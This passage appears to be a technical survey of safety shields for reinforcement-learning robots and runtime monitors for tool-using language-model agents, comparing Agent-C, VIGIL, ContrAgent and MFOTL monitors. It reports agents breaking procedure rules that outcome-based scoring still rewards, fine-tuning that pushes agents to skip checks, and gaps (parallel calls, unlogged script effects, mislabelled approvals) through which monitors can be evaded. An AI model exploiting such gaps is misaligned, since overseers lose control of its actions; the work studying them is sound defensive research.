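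| Agent | Risk without a shield | Risk with a per-action shield | Risk with a shield that limits total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 47.9% | 47.9% | 1.0% |
| Timid | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Random | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.5% |

The per-action shield blocked nothing, because no single choice added enough risk to trigger it. The difference between 6.3% and 47.9% therefore came entirely from the agents' training. The shield in the last column kept all three agents within the limit. Shields that set a total amount of risk the agent may take over the run also keep it within the limit.

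In some environments, a shield that limits total risk has to block acceptable policies. Suppose a passing bed sends the robot into corridor A or B with equal probability, each corridor has a safe route and a route that always leads to a violation, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the bad route in only one corridor is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always leads to a violation. When the robot chooses the bad route in A, the shield has no information about what the same policy would have done in B. If the shield allows the bad route in both corridors, it allows the policy that always leads to a violation, and if it blocks the route in either, it blocks an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and allow every acceptable policy unchanged.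 At a limit of 0, the ordinary absolute shield does both.

Their solution is to build the shield from recorded behaviour. The shield allows only the safest actions at first, then adds a recorded choice if even the worst policy this would allow still meets the limit. Choices added early use up the available risk, so a shield built from the old policy's runs may block much of what the new policy proposes. The limit still holds after a change of reward, but the robot may be less useful until the engineer rebuilds the shield.

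The shield must also stay fixed during a run. If it could start allowing new choices mid-run, it might allow the bad route in A on one run and, after a reset to the original shield, the bad route in B on another. Each decision would look acceptable, but the resulting policy would break the rule on every run. Heck and colleagues therefore update the shield only between runs and carry the choices it already allows into later runs.

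Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost for ProSh that also holds for any reward. But an engineer who measured the critic's error only on the old policy's trips could set the bound too low, since the new policy may reach states where the critic is least accurate.

### Requirements that something eventually happens

"The robot eventually delivers" is a liveness property, so a shield can't enforce it just by blocking actions that would violate it in finite time. The shield can block actions that would make delivery impossible, such as leaving the charger with too little power to reach the ward, but whether the robot then delivers depends on the policy.

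In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues prove that with such a shield, every fair policy reaches its goal with probability 1. A policy is fair if, in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Many learning algorithms meet this condition during training because they sometimes act at random. If the robot picks a random action 10% of the time and has four to choose from, it takes each at least 2.5% of the time. A robot parked at base would then set off after 40 steps on average.

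After training, engineers often turn this random exploration off. If the new reward is higher for standing still, the robot may then stay at base forever without breaking a safety rule. A policy that remains fair can also become useless. Suppose the reward model scores standing still one point higher than leaving, and $\beta$, the weight on staying close to the old policy, is 0.1. Fine-tuning then divides the odds of leaving by about 22,000. The theorem still holds, but at one step per second the average wait grows from 40 seconds to about ten days.

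Carr and colleagues note that their guarantee puts no upper limit on the number of steps. In one of their simulated tasks, reaching a goal while evading another robot, a random policy behind the shield succeeded in only 8% of episodes. A conservative model is enough for safety, but liveness also requires the model to contain exactly the transitions that are possible, because an impossible one, such as a porter unlocking a door that is always locked, might be the only route to the goal.

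In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) remove the dependence on exploration. Their shield shifts the policy's action probabilities towards actions that make progress, and an engineer can adjust the strength of this shift while the robot is running. They prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification. The shield depends on which transitions are possible but not on their probabilities or the reward, so the engineer can keep it when the reward changes. In a simulated factory, the robot visited the required areas more often under a stronger setting but performed somewhat worse on its original task.

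The hospital could set a delivery deadline instead, but a crowded corridor might make it impossible for any absolute shield to guarantee one.

### Removing the shield after training

An engineer may want to remove a shield that is slow or too cautious once the agent seems to have learned the rule. Carr and colleagues tested this in six simulated environments where the agent saw only part of the state. They trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. The table gives the average number of violations per environment across 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

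| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield and then removed it. Phasing the shield out prevented almost all the violations that occurred without a shield, but switching it off at once prevented only about half. These results do not fully support their claim that agents remain safe after initial learning behind a shield.

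The agents whose shield was phased out did better because they could learn from mistakes. As the shield acted less often, they sometimes received a negative reward after choosing a forbidden action. Their later safety came from that reward, so further training on another reward could undo it. Even if they had committed no violations, that would have been evidence only about those policies in those environments, whereas the proof for an active shield also covers policies not yet trained.

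Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent that never experiences a violation may also come to rely on the shield. Suppose the hospital's policy proposes early entry on 30% of its visits to uncleared rooms because the shield always turns the proposal into a wait. Removing the shield could make 30% of those visits violations. The engineer can estimate this risk in advance by counting rejected proposals. If the shield instead gives the policy a list of allowed actions, the final choices will always look safe, so the engineer has to record the policy's preferences before the shield removes the forbidden actions.

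Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce this dependence by subtracting a penalty for each correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the size of the correction, which encourages the policy to propose actions that need none. This penalty worked best among those tested, though it gives no guarantee. Its effect also depends on how large the weight $\alpha$ is relative to the rest of the reward, so a setting that worked with one reward model may be too weak for the next.

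An agent that earns high reward may still need its shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few violations. Oh et al. and Wu et al. avoid this problem by using the same filter in training and deployment. This also improves performance, because a policy trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that the filter rejects, which makes the robot move jerkily.

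### Preference data from shielded runs

While the shield works, staff compare only runs that follow the rule, so the reward model has no data on blocked behaviour and may score it highly. Suppose staff prefer faster runs and the fitted score falls by half a point for each minute of delivery time. An early entry that saves four minutes would score two points higher than waiting, and the model would predict that 88% of raters prefer it.

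The isolation rule makes this worse because it blocks entry only before clearance. The data contain many entries, all of them permitted and most of them part of successful deliveries. If the reward model receives the robot's position but not the automaton's state, it can't distinguish an early entry from a permitted one and will score both as good.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) examines a related problem in exploration. If a rule always blocks an action in some state, the agent never learns what the action is worth there. If the rule depends on how the agent reached the state, the agent may still be able to try every action in every state. For example, an agent on a small grid that is banned from moving right twice in a row can still make every move in every cell by some route. But if it may move right only after two moves up,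 it can never move right in the lower two rows. Chen's results concern agents that learn values from their own experience. Data on permitted uses of an action can mislead a reward model whose inputs don't show why the action was permitted.

This gap matters only once the hospital removes the shield, raises its risk threshold or narrows the rule. In the driving study by Karagulle and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on compliant runs scored the safe run higher in 40% of pairs that included a violation. Before relaxing a shield, the engineer should list the actions that would become available, simulate runs that use them, and have staff compare these with compliant runs. The simulated recordings should show whether the room had clearance, and the reward model should receive the same information. The hospital should keep blocking any action the rule still forbids, even if the new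 comparisons give it a low score.

### What each change does to each method

The table covers each change separately. "Reward model retrained" means the policy is unchanged, although fine-tuning usually follows. "Enforcement removed" means the hospital stops using the method.

| Method | Reward model retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Detector retrained | Enforcement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | Holds, because the shield doesn't use the reward | Holds for every policy if the five premises still hold | Needs a new label audit, because the proof covers reported labels | Lost, because nothing blocks a forbidden action |
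| Probabilistic shield with a limit per action | Holds, because the risk calculation doesn't use the reward | The limit per action holds, but total risk may rise if the policy takes more risks | Needs a new audit, because wrong labels make the calculated risks wrong | Lost, because risky actions can now pass |
| Reward machine | The machine still pays the same rewards, but learned scores may now outweigh its penalty | No limit on violations before or after, so the new policy needs testing | The machine may reward or penalize the wrong events | Further training may undo the learned behaviour, because violations no longer cost anything |
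| Weighted STL | The ranking holds for any positive weights, because they don't change a score's sign | The ranking holds, but doesn't limit how often the policy breaks the rule | Needs a new audit, because a wrong signal can change the sign | Lost, because another score may rank violations higher |
| Held-out test of average cost | Holds for the tested policy while the cost model and conditions of use stay the same | Lost, because the test covered a different policy | Needs a new test if the detector affects the policy or the cost model | The old result stands, but later policies have no guarantee |
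| Runtime monitor | Holds, because the monitor reads only the trace | Holds for violations that show in the trace | Needs a new audit, because missed events hide violations | Lost, because nobody receives a report |

A hospital that combines these methods has to track each guarantee separately. For example, after fine-tuning it can keep its absolute shield but has to repeat the test of average cost on fresh data.

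### Checks after each training round

The hospital should expect no violations with the shield on, so finding one means a premise has failed. As in the label audit, somebody has to count violations using sources the shield doesn't rely on, such as the infection-control team's records and a separate door sensor.

The engineer should also compare the robot's recorded movements with the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model is wrong if an event it rules out occurs. If the robot takes three cells to stop when the model allows at most two, the engineer has to correct the model and recompute the shield, even if nobody was in danger.

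A sudden change in how often the shield intervenes is a useful warning. The hospital should count interventions per visit to an uncleared room, since the total also depends on how many rooms are under isolation. If the shield blocked 40 entries per 1,000 visits before fine-tuning and 400 afterwards, the new reward probably favours early entry. The shield may still stop every attempt, but a sign the detector misses is now more dangerous because the policy is more likely to try to enter. A fall to zero could mean that the policy has learned to wait or that the detector has stopped recognizing signs, and only independent labels can show which has happened.

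If the hospital finds no violations, it can use the rule of three to bound the true rate. A policy that breaks the rule in a proportion $p$ of runs completes $n$ independent runs without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean runs bound the violation rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Runs past the same covered sign on one afternoon aren't independent, and deliveries that go nowhere near an isolated room say little about the rule. The test also has to use one fixed policy. Adding last month's runs to this month's would mix two policies that may fail at different rates.

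Repeating the test every month makes an error more likely over the year. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a policy whose violation rate is above its stated bound. If the hospital tests 12 such policies in a year, the chance of passing at least one is as high as 46%. To limit that chance to 5%, the hospital can divide the 5% equally among the tests, allowing each 0.42%. Each policy then needs about 5,480 clean runs for the same 0.1% bound. If the hospital doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can allow round $k$ an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The first round then needs about 3,700 clean runs and the twelfth about 8,000.

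At 100 relevant deliveries a day, 5,480 runs take 55 days, so a hospital that retrains every month would replace each policy before testing was complete. It could retrain less often, accept a looser bound or run most of the tests in a simulator. Simulated runs can show what the new policy proposes and whether the shield blocks it, but the hospital still needs real deliveries to check whether the camera recognizes the signs on the new routes.

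## Runtime monitors for language model agents

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to answer billing questions. The language model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund $40 on order 17" that ordinary software carries out. Nobody has a model of everything that patients and databases might do next, so an engineer can't compute a winning region as they could for the robot. They can instead install a runtime monitor between the language model and its tools. The monitor checks each proposed call in light of the calls so far and refuses any that would break a rule. Because it doesn't look ahead as a shield does, it can stop a forbidden refund but can't keep the agent out of dead ends.

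### One rule over five calls

The billing office's rule is "no refund before identity is verified". It has the same form as the isolation rule:

$$\neg\,\text{refund} \;\; \mathbf{W} \;\; \text{verified}$$

The monitor turns each call into an event and updates its state. It starts in *unverified* and moves to *verified* when an identity check succeeds. One session might look like this:

| Call | What the agent proposes | Decision | Tool's result | State afterwards |
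|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | allow | order details | *unverified* |
| 2 | Refund $40 on order 17 | refuse | none | *unverified* |
| 3 | Check identity by email | allow | no such user | *unverified* |
| 4 | Check identity by name and postcode | allow | match | *verified* |
| 5 | Refund $40 on order 17 | allow | refund issued | *verified* |

Calls 2 and 5 are identical, so a filter that looks at one call at a time would have to allow both or refuse both. Call 3 shows why the label *verified* has to depend on the tool's result. If the labelling function set the label whenever the agent called the tool, a failed check would unlock refunds. The model's own text can't replace the tool's result because, as *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out, a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval.

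An ordinary safety automaton would move to *violated* at call 2 and stay there, so the monitor would refuse the legitimate refund in call 5. Ferrando avoids this by separating attempts from completed effects. The monitor checks whether the completed calls plus the pending one obey the rule. Since call 2 never ran, it doesn't count against call 5, although an audit log should still record it. Resetting the monitor after every refusal would be a poor fix because it could also erase the record of a successful identity check.

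The formula still has a gap. After call 4, it allows every refund in the session, including one on another customer's order. A better rule names the customer and sets a time limit:

$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall c\;\big(\text{refund}(c) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[0,30]}\;\text{verified}(c)\big)$$

Here $c$ stands for any customer, and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,30]}$ means "at some point in the last 30 minutes". The formula is written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which can refer to all customers at once ("first-order") and specify lengths of time ("metric"). Plain LTL would need a separate atomic proposition for every customer, fixed in advance.

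### Four designs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a rule language with predicates such as Before, After, Forall and Exists. A Before rule can require that an identity check has already succeeded before a refund and that the verified customer owns the order. Checking ownership may need data that no tool call has returned, so rules can also read the tools' databases through functions that the tools' developers supply.

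Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. If $\tau$ is the trace so far and $\varphi$ the specification, a pending call $x$ passes if

$$\text{some continuation } v \text{ exists such that } \tau\, x\, v \models \varphi$$

The rule "close every file you open" doesn't stop the agent from opening a file, because the agent can still close it later. If the session ends with the file open, Agent-C reports an error.

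Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is writing it. With an open-weight model, Agent-C backtracks, deleting a forbidden call back to the tool's name and letting the model generate another. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. When Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, backtracking completed 42% of tasks and used 359 output tokens per model invocation, while prompting again completed 37% and used 600.

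*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive rules from the documentation of "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. The rules have six basic forms, including "never A", "A only after B" and "B at some point after every A". A rule can also require two steps to use the same value, so that validating one file doesn't permit the release of another.

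VIGIL converts everything recorded in the trace into a list of facts and assumes that anything not listed did not happen. A solver then checks whether the facts contradict each rule. If they do, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the offending call. The software that runs the agent denies this call before it takes effect. It can then stop the session, ask a person, or restore an earlier checkpoint.

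*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes the symbolic contracts that ContrAgent uses. A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. Both are formulas in LTL over finite traces. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that refunds come only after approval and never exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, it violates the guarantee and the monitor refuses the call. An operator can then see that the agent was at fault, not the policy service.

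After each event, ContrAgent works out what the rest of the trace must satisfy. An engineer derives the automaton for the isolation rule in the same way. The computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the session, and the checks don't use a language model. ContrAgent explains each refusal, with a message such as "call check_policy first". Contracts can also require follow-up actions. ContrAgent reminds the agent when one becomes required and checks at the end of the session whether the agent has done it.

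In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) write rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) for an agent that plans medical evacuations. One rule lets the agent share a casualty's record with a partner only if someone has recently authorised it. Another requires launch within an hour of an urgent report. Separate checks cover locations and the content of text. The monitor applies each call to a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the outcome passes the checks.

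### Safety, task success and delay

The studies used different tests, so the table can't rank the designs. Arrows lead from results without the monitor to results with it.

| Design | Test | Safety | Task success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues | 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs that followed the policy: 93% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 333 → 480 seconds per task, measured with Qwen3-32B on retail and airline tasks |
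| VIGIL, by Li and colleagues | 152 recorded runs | Caught 69 of 72 violations, flagged 8 of 80 compliant runs | Not tested, since the runs were recordings | 4.38 seconds per run, of which the solver check took 0.27 |
| ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues | 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked: 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% | 0.135 seconds added per task |
| Evacuation monitor, by Kekatos and colleagues | 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner | Missions that reached a forbidden state: 77% → 0% | 100% → 85% | About 5 microseconds per event |

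Agent-C's perfect score was expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it releases keeps the trace compliant with the rules as written. The higher task success is more surprising, but some of it may come from the scoring, which counts an agent as having failed if it gives the correct refund without verifying identity. Qwen3-32B's success on retail tasks rose from 26% to 53% with the monitor. Without it, the model had followed the policy in only 38% of runs. In 17 further retail tasks, simulated users asked for things the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in five of them without the monitor and in none with it.

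An agent can easily score well on safety by refusing too much. When Xiao and colleagues put the procedure into the agent's prompt, safety reached 94% but success fell to 64%. Having a second language model judge each call brought safety to 98%, but the agent then completed only 24% of permitted tasks. Prompting worked less well as procedures grew longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under contracts completed all of them.

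The 98% figure depends on whether the contracts cover the rules that matter. Xiao and colleagues also replayed the contracts on 5,435 recorded runs that benchmark labels marked as unsafe, and the contracts caught only about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential atomic proposition raised this by 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the remaining misses came from gaps in the contracts, not from wrong labels.

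VIGIL's false alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where almost half the runs contained a violation. If only one run in 100 contained a violation, VIGIL would catch about 10 violations in 1,000 runs and flag about 99 compliant runs, so only one alert in 11 would be real. In one false alarm, the language model omitted the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

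Lower task success doesn't always mean the monitor is faulty. In the evacuation study, the planner abandoned 60 of the 400 missions, and in all 60 it could reach no permitted facility. About 80% of the missions in which the monitor refused at least one call still ended in a permitted delivery. These results cover the location and text checks as well as the MFOTL rules. The planner was a fixed program, and a test with a small language model had only 12 runs per condition.

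### What the trace has to record

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested MFOTL rules offline on recorded runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They replayed GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, which tests whether untrusted text can divert an agent from its task, and tool-call chains from STAC, in which individually harmless calls add up to harm.

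| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, all attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

Because the general rules flag almost a third of benign runs, Kekatos and colleagues recommend using them to choose runs for a person to review, not to block calls. Timing also limits the rules' use for prevention. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 18%.

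The results also provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the recordings lack most of the history that the rules refer to. No AgentDojo run contains an explicit approval, so the rule "no payment without earlier approval" flags every payment, as a keyword filter would. None of the recordings has real timestamps, so rules with deadlines can't be checked on them. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express.

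Where the recordings contained useful history, a more specific rule allowed payments only to accounts that had already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 benign banking runs, but detection fell from 79% to 70%.

Adding an approval field to the log wouldn't be enough, because an AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C, the user can reply to the agent during the run. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. In STAC, approval came before the harmful step in only 0.6% of chains.

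One proposal is to record twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before and after, and the trust domain the data came from. Which of these a monitor needs depends on the rule. Ferrando's general condition is that two histories requiring different decisions must leave different records, because a monitor that reads only the record could not otherwise be right about both.

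An experiment by Ferrando shows that a monitor with an incomplete record can allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. The rule was that an agent could send a report on an incident only after approval for that incident. With the full record, the monitor blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the incident number, it allowed a report on one incident after approval for another. When it saw only the reporting tool's events and not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports. Removing irrelevant events can also cause errors if a rule counts time in steps, because an old approval then appears more recent.

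Some actions do not appear in the trace. In one violation that VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rule required an integrity check between the two steps, but the trace recorded only the call that started the script. Li and colleagues suggest observing more of what happens inside such scripts.

### Checking a monitor against another engine

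A monitor is also a program and can contain mistakes. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with MonPoly, an established MFOTL engine. They exported 18 test runs as a log with 32 time points and wrote the temporal rules as six formulas. Both monitors reported violations at the same six time points.

When the comparison was repeated with DejaVu, an engine that uses a different algorithm, it found five of the six violations. The basic version of DejaVu has no time windows, so it could check only the rules without deadlines. It missed a launch that had every clearance but came too late.

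Six violations are a small sample. Ferrando checked a monitor more systematically by generating every sequence of one to four events from a set of six. The monitor's 5,910 verdicts on these 1,554 sequences all matched those of an independently written evaluator. One rule accepted approvals up to six steps old, a limit that sequences of four events can't reach, so Ferrando added 35 longer cases around the limits.

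Agreement between engines doesn't validate the labels, because engines that read the same faulty labels will make the same mistakes. In the offline study, four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, and one of them runs on an algorithm with a machine-checked proof, but all four read the same labels. On AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues found that their labelling program counted any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, so it mislabelled unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also mistook some read-only lookups for approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

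Randomly varied test runs can expose errors of this kind. In the evacuation study, one part of the program looked up authorisations by the partner's name and another by the destination's security domain. The hand-written tests didn't reveal this mismatch. In the randomly varied tests, the monitor refused all 33 runs in which somebody had properly authorised a data feed.

### When the monitored model learns from feedback

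Suppose patients rate their sessions with the billing agent, and the hospital fine-tunes the model on these ratings. Patients like quick refunds, so the model may learn to skip the identity check. The update can weaken a rule that exists only in the prompt or in the model's training, but if a monitor outside the model enforces the rule, the rule, the stored trace and the refusal mechanism stay the same. Agent-C's proof makes no assumption about the model's weights, and Kekatos and colleagues describe their framework as independent of weights, provided that every consequential action passes through the monitor.

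According to Ferrando, a monitor prevents every forbidden effect if every effect passes through it, it checks and releases calls one at a time, it rejects every unsafe call, and no call goes ahead when the monitor fails. As with a shield's premises, fine-tuning can reveal that one of these conditions never held. Suppose the hospital allows one refund per order, and the updated model starts sending several calls at once. If the monitor checks two refunds on the same order before either is complete, both pass. The updated model may also start reaching the same effect by a route the monitor doesn't cover.

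The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash-Lite and kept the same contracts. Safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt. When the contracts were enforced from outside the model, safety stayed at 98%, although task success fell from 90% to 68%. This test doesn't settle what fine-tuning would do, because a weaker model may just follow instructions less reliably, whereas preference training can reward violations.

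None of these six studies fine-tunes a model with a monitor in place. Xiao and colleagues leave it to future work to turn contracts into reward machines for further training. The offline study also leaves to future work how agents adapt once a monitor blocks them.

As with missed isolation signs, a monitor's misses matter more once training makes the agent attempt violations more often. VIGIL missed 3 of 72 violations in its test. At that rate, if the share of sessions with an early refund proposal rose from 5% to 60%, the number of violations the monitor let through would rise from about two to about 25 per 1,000 sessions.

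Ratings based on outcomes can encourage violations, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct outcome. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores only the final state of the database. Its policies forbid an agent to send the user a message and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, and feedback on outcomes alone would have rewarded all of those runs.

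A finished transcript, like a recording of a shielded run, omits what the monitor blocked. When Agent-C deletes a forbidden call and the model replaces it with a permitted one, only the replacement remains in the transcript, so the hospital has to log deleted calls separately.

If a language model translated the rules, the hospital also has to control updates to that translator. VIGIL uses a language model to compile its rules, so a new version of that model could produce different rules from the same documentation. Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled rules to save time. Storing rules that a person has reviewed would also keep them fixed when the agent or the translator changes.

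## Where the approach stops scaling to open-ended agents

The billing agent has a short list of tools. Suppose the hospital now gives a language model a desktop computer with a browser, a mailbox and a command line, and asks it to clear a backlog of insurance claims. The engineer who built the robot's shield could search every state, model what each action might cause, define *enter* and *cleared* exactly, and list every command that could reach the motors. On the desktop, the engineer may not be able to do any of these things, though some are much easier to make possible again than others.

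### Too many states

The running time of the shield algorithm is proportional to the number of states, but that number doubles with every true-or-false variable. If a hospital has 40 rooms and each is either isolated or open, there are

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

combinations, before counting the robot's position. Storing one bit for each takes about 137 gigabytes. With ten more rooms it takes 141 terabytes.

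*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, which is equivalent to a little over 30 true-or-false variables. Most of the saving therefore has to come from pruning, which means leaving out features that don't affect safety. In the hospital, an isolation order for one room doesn't apply to the others, so the engineer can go further and build 40 small shields with a few dozen states each. This works because a robot that stops in the corridor obeys all 40 rules. Where rules can conflict, separate shields may leave no permitted action, as happened with the supplier's fire-door filter.

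Pruning doesn't help with every difficulty. According to the same overview, computing policies is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) when the agent sees only part of the state, and most verification problems are undecidable for several agents without central control. Engineers can sometimes still compute a cautious shield that permits only some of the safe actions.

For continuous motion, conventional methods divide the state space into a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid with a form of recovery-based shield. The engineer certifies a controller only for a small region around a stable state, and a learned backup policy steers the system back to that region from farther away. The backup policy needs no proof because a simulation before each action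 checks whether it would bring the system back. The shield replaces the main policy's command with the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible.

Yun and colleagues tested this on a wheeled vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling. It never broke the limit over ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each. When they removed the safety layer after training, no episode was safe. With two walls added, safety stayed at 100% and the computing time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. The computing time for the slowest part of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would need $10^{20}$ cells for the quadrotor.

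That is an advance in the number of physical variables a guarantee can cover. It doesn't extend to rules with memory or to new kinds of event, and the proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics and limits that an engineer can write as smooth inequalities. A desktop computer has no comparable dynamics or limits. A one-kilobyte file has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, and the engineer can't prune them if the rule is "never send out patient data", because whether sending a file breaks that rule depends on its contents.

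### No model of what happens next

Suppose the desktop agent cancels the nightly backup at 5 p.m. to free disk space, and no rule forbids this. At midnight a scheduled migration erases the old disk, and the hospital loses the day's claims. By then a monitor has no tool call to block. The corridor shield prevents this kind of mistake because it has a model of braking. A shield could have blocked the cancellation only if its model included the migration.

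Checking possible continuations of the trace, as Agent-C does, doesn't close this gap. The continuation "somebody runs another backup before midnight" satisfies the rules even if nobody plans to run one. A shield needs a model because it has to consider every response, not just one favourable continuation.

The most ambitious proposal for extending shields to much more capable systems is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. A shield is a small instance of this design. The design doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether anyone can interpret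 it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the bottom, assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. A learned black-box simulator is one step up. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws. Engineers can write a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or a hospital. For these harder cases, they suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, or that a learning system could keep a probability distribution over many candidate models.

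People are the hardest part to model. The paper proposes specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them. As with the shield that allowed for every brake failure, the result can be too cautious to be useful. If a clerk might do anything with an email, the verifier may have to forbid all emails.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex for a sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take account of the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

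$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent has only a 37% guaranteed chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about 0.001% per step, and someone has to justify that figure for situations nobody has seen.

The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right about deliberate takeovers, but an agent can cancel a backup without foreseeing the consequences. People also may not be able to audit an accurate model inside an AI, and the paper accepts that interpretability and accuracy may conflict. Its last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can check a written model for the missing migration, but the guarantee is still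 void if nobody notices the omission.

The proposal is a research programme, not a working system. Obtaining a reliable world model is also a problem for researchers who build shields, though on a smaller scale, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it as an open challenge.

### Words without an exact detector

Dalrymple and colleagues use the rule "never give harmful advice" to show why some rules are hard to formalise. Its formula, **G** ¬harmful, looks as simple as the isolation rule, but "harmful" is difficult to define. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so an exact definition needs a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline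 cases under either definition. A rule against lying has similar problems.

An engineer can train a detector from examples. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe that labelling functions become harder to write by hand as environments grow more complex. They train classifiers for the atomic propositions on labelled runs, then combine them with a reward machine. In an image-based gridworld and a simulated robot task, their agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the labelled data. But the gridworld's propositions were statements like "the agent is at a red object". The method also assumes that every state has a true label, even if the agent can't observe it, and it isn't clear that every message has a true label for *deceptive*.

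The hospital could also ask a second language model to judge each message. The formula **G** ¬deceptive then stays exact, but its input becomes statistical. If each message has a probability of at most $\delta$ of being deceptive and still passing the judge, then over $n$ messages

$$P(\text{at least one deceptive message passes}) \le n\delta$$

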